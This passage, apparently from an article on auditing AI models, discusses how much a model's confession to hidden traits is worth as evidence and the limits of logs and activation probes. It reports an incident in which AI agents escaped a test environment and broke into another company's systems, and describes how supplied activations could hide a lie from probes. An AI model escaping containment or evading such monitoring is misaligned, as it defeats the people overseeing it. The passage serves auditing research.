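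A confession is stronger evidence from some models than from others. Cooney and colleagues asked unmodified models about four hidden traits they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, and two Qwen models in at most 2.5%. If a model with the trait would confess half the time, a confession would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for Llama and at least 20 for the Qwen models.

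Logs of a model's actions are usually better corroboration, because they don't depend on what the model believes or how it describes its work. But auditors may not get them, or may get them only from the developer they are auditing. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation of a breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

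Access to activations helps an auditor only if they come from the conversation she is auditing. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues used small classification programs instead of language models to simulate a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different query. An auditor who saw only the final answers could not detect the substitution, but detection improved as she saw more of the internal calculations. If a developer supplied activations from a harmless conversation, even a perfectly accurate probe would not flag a lie in the audited one.
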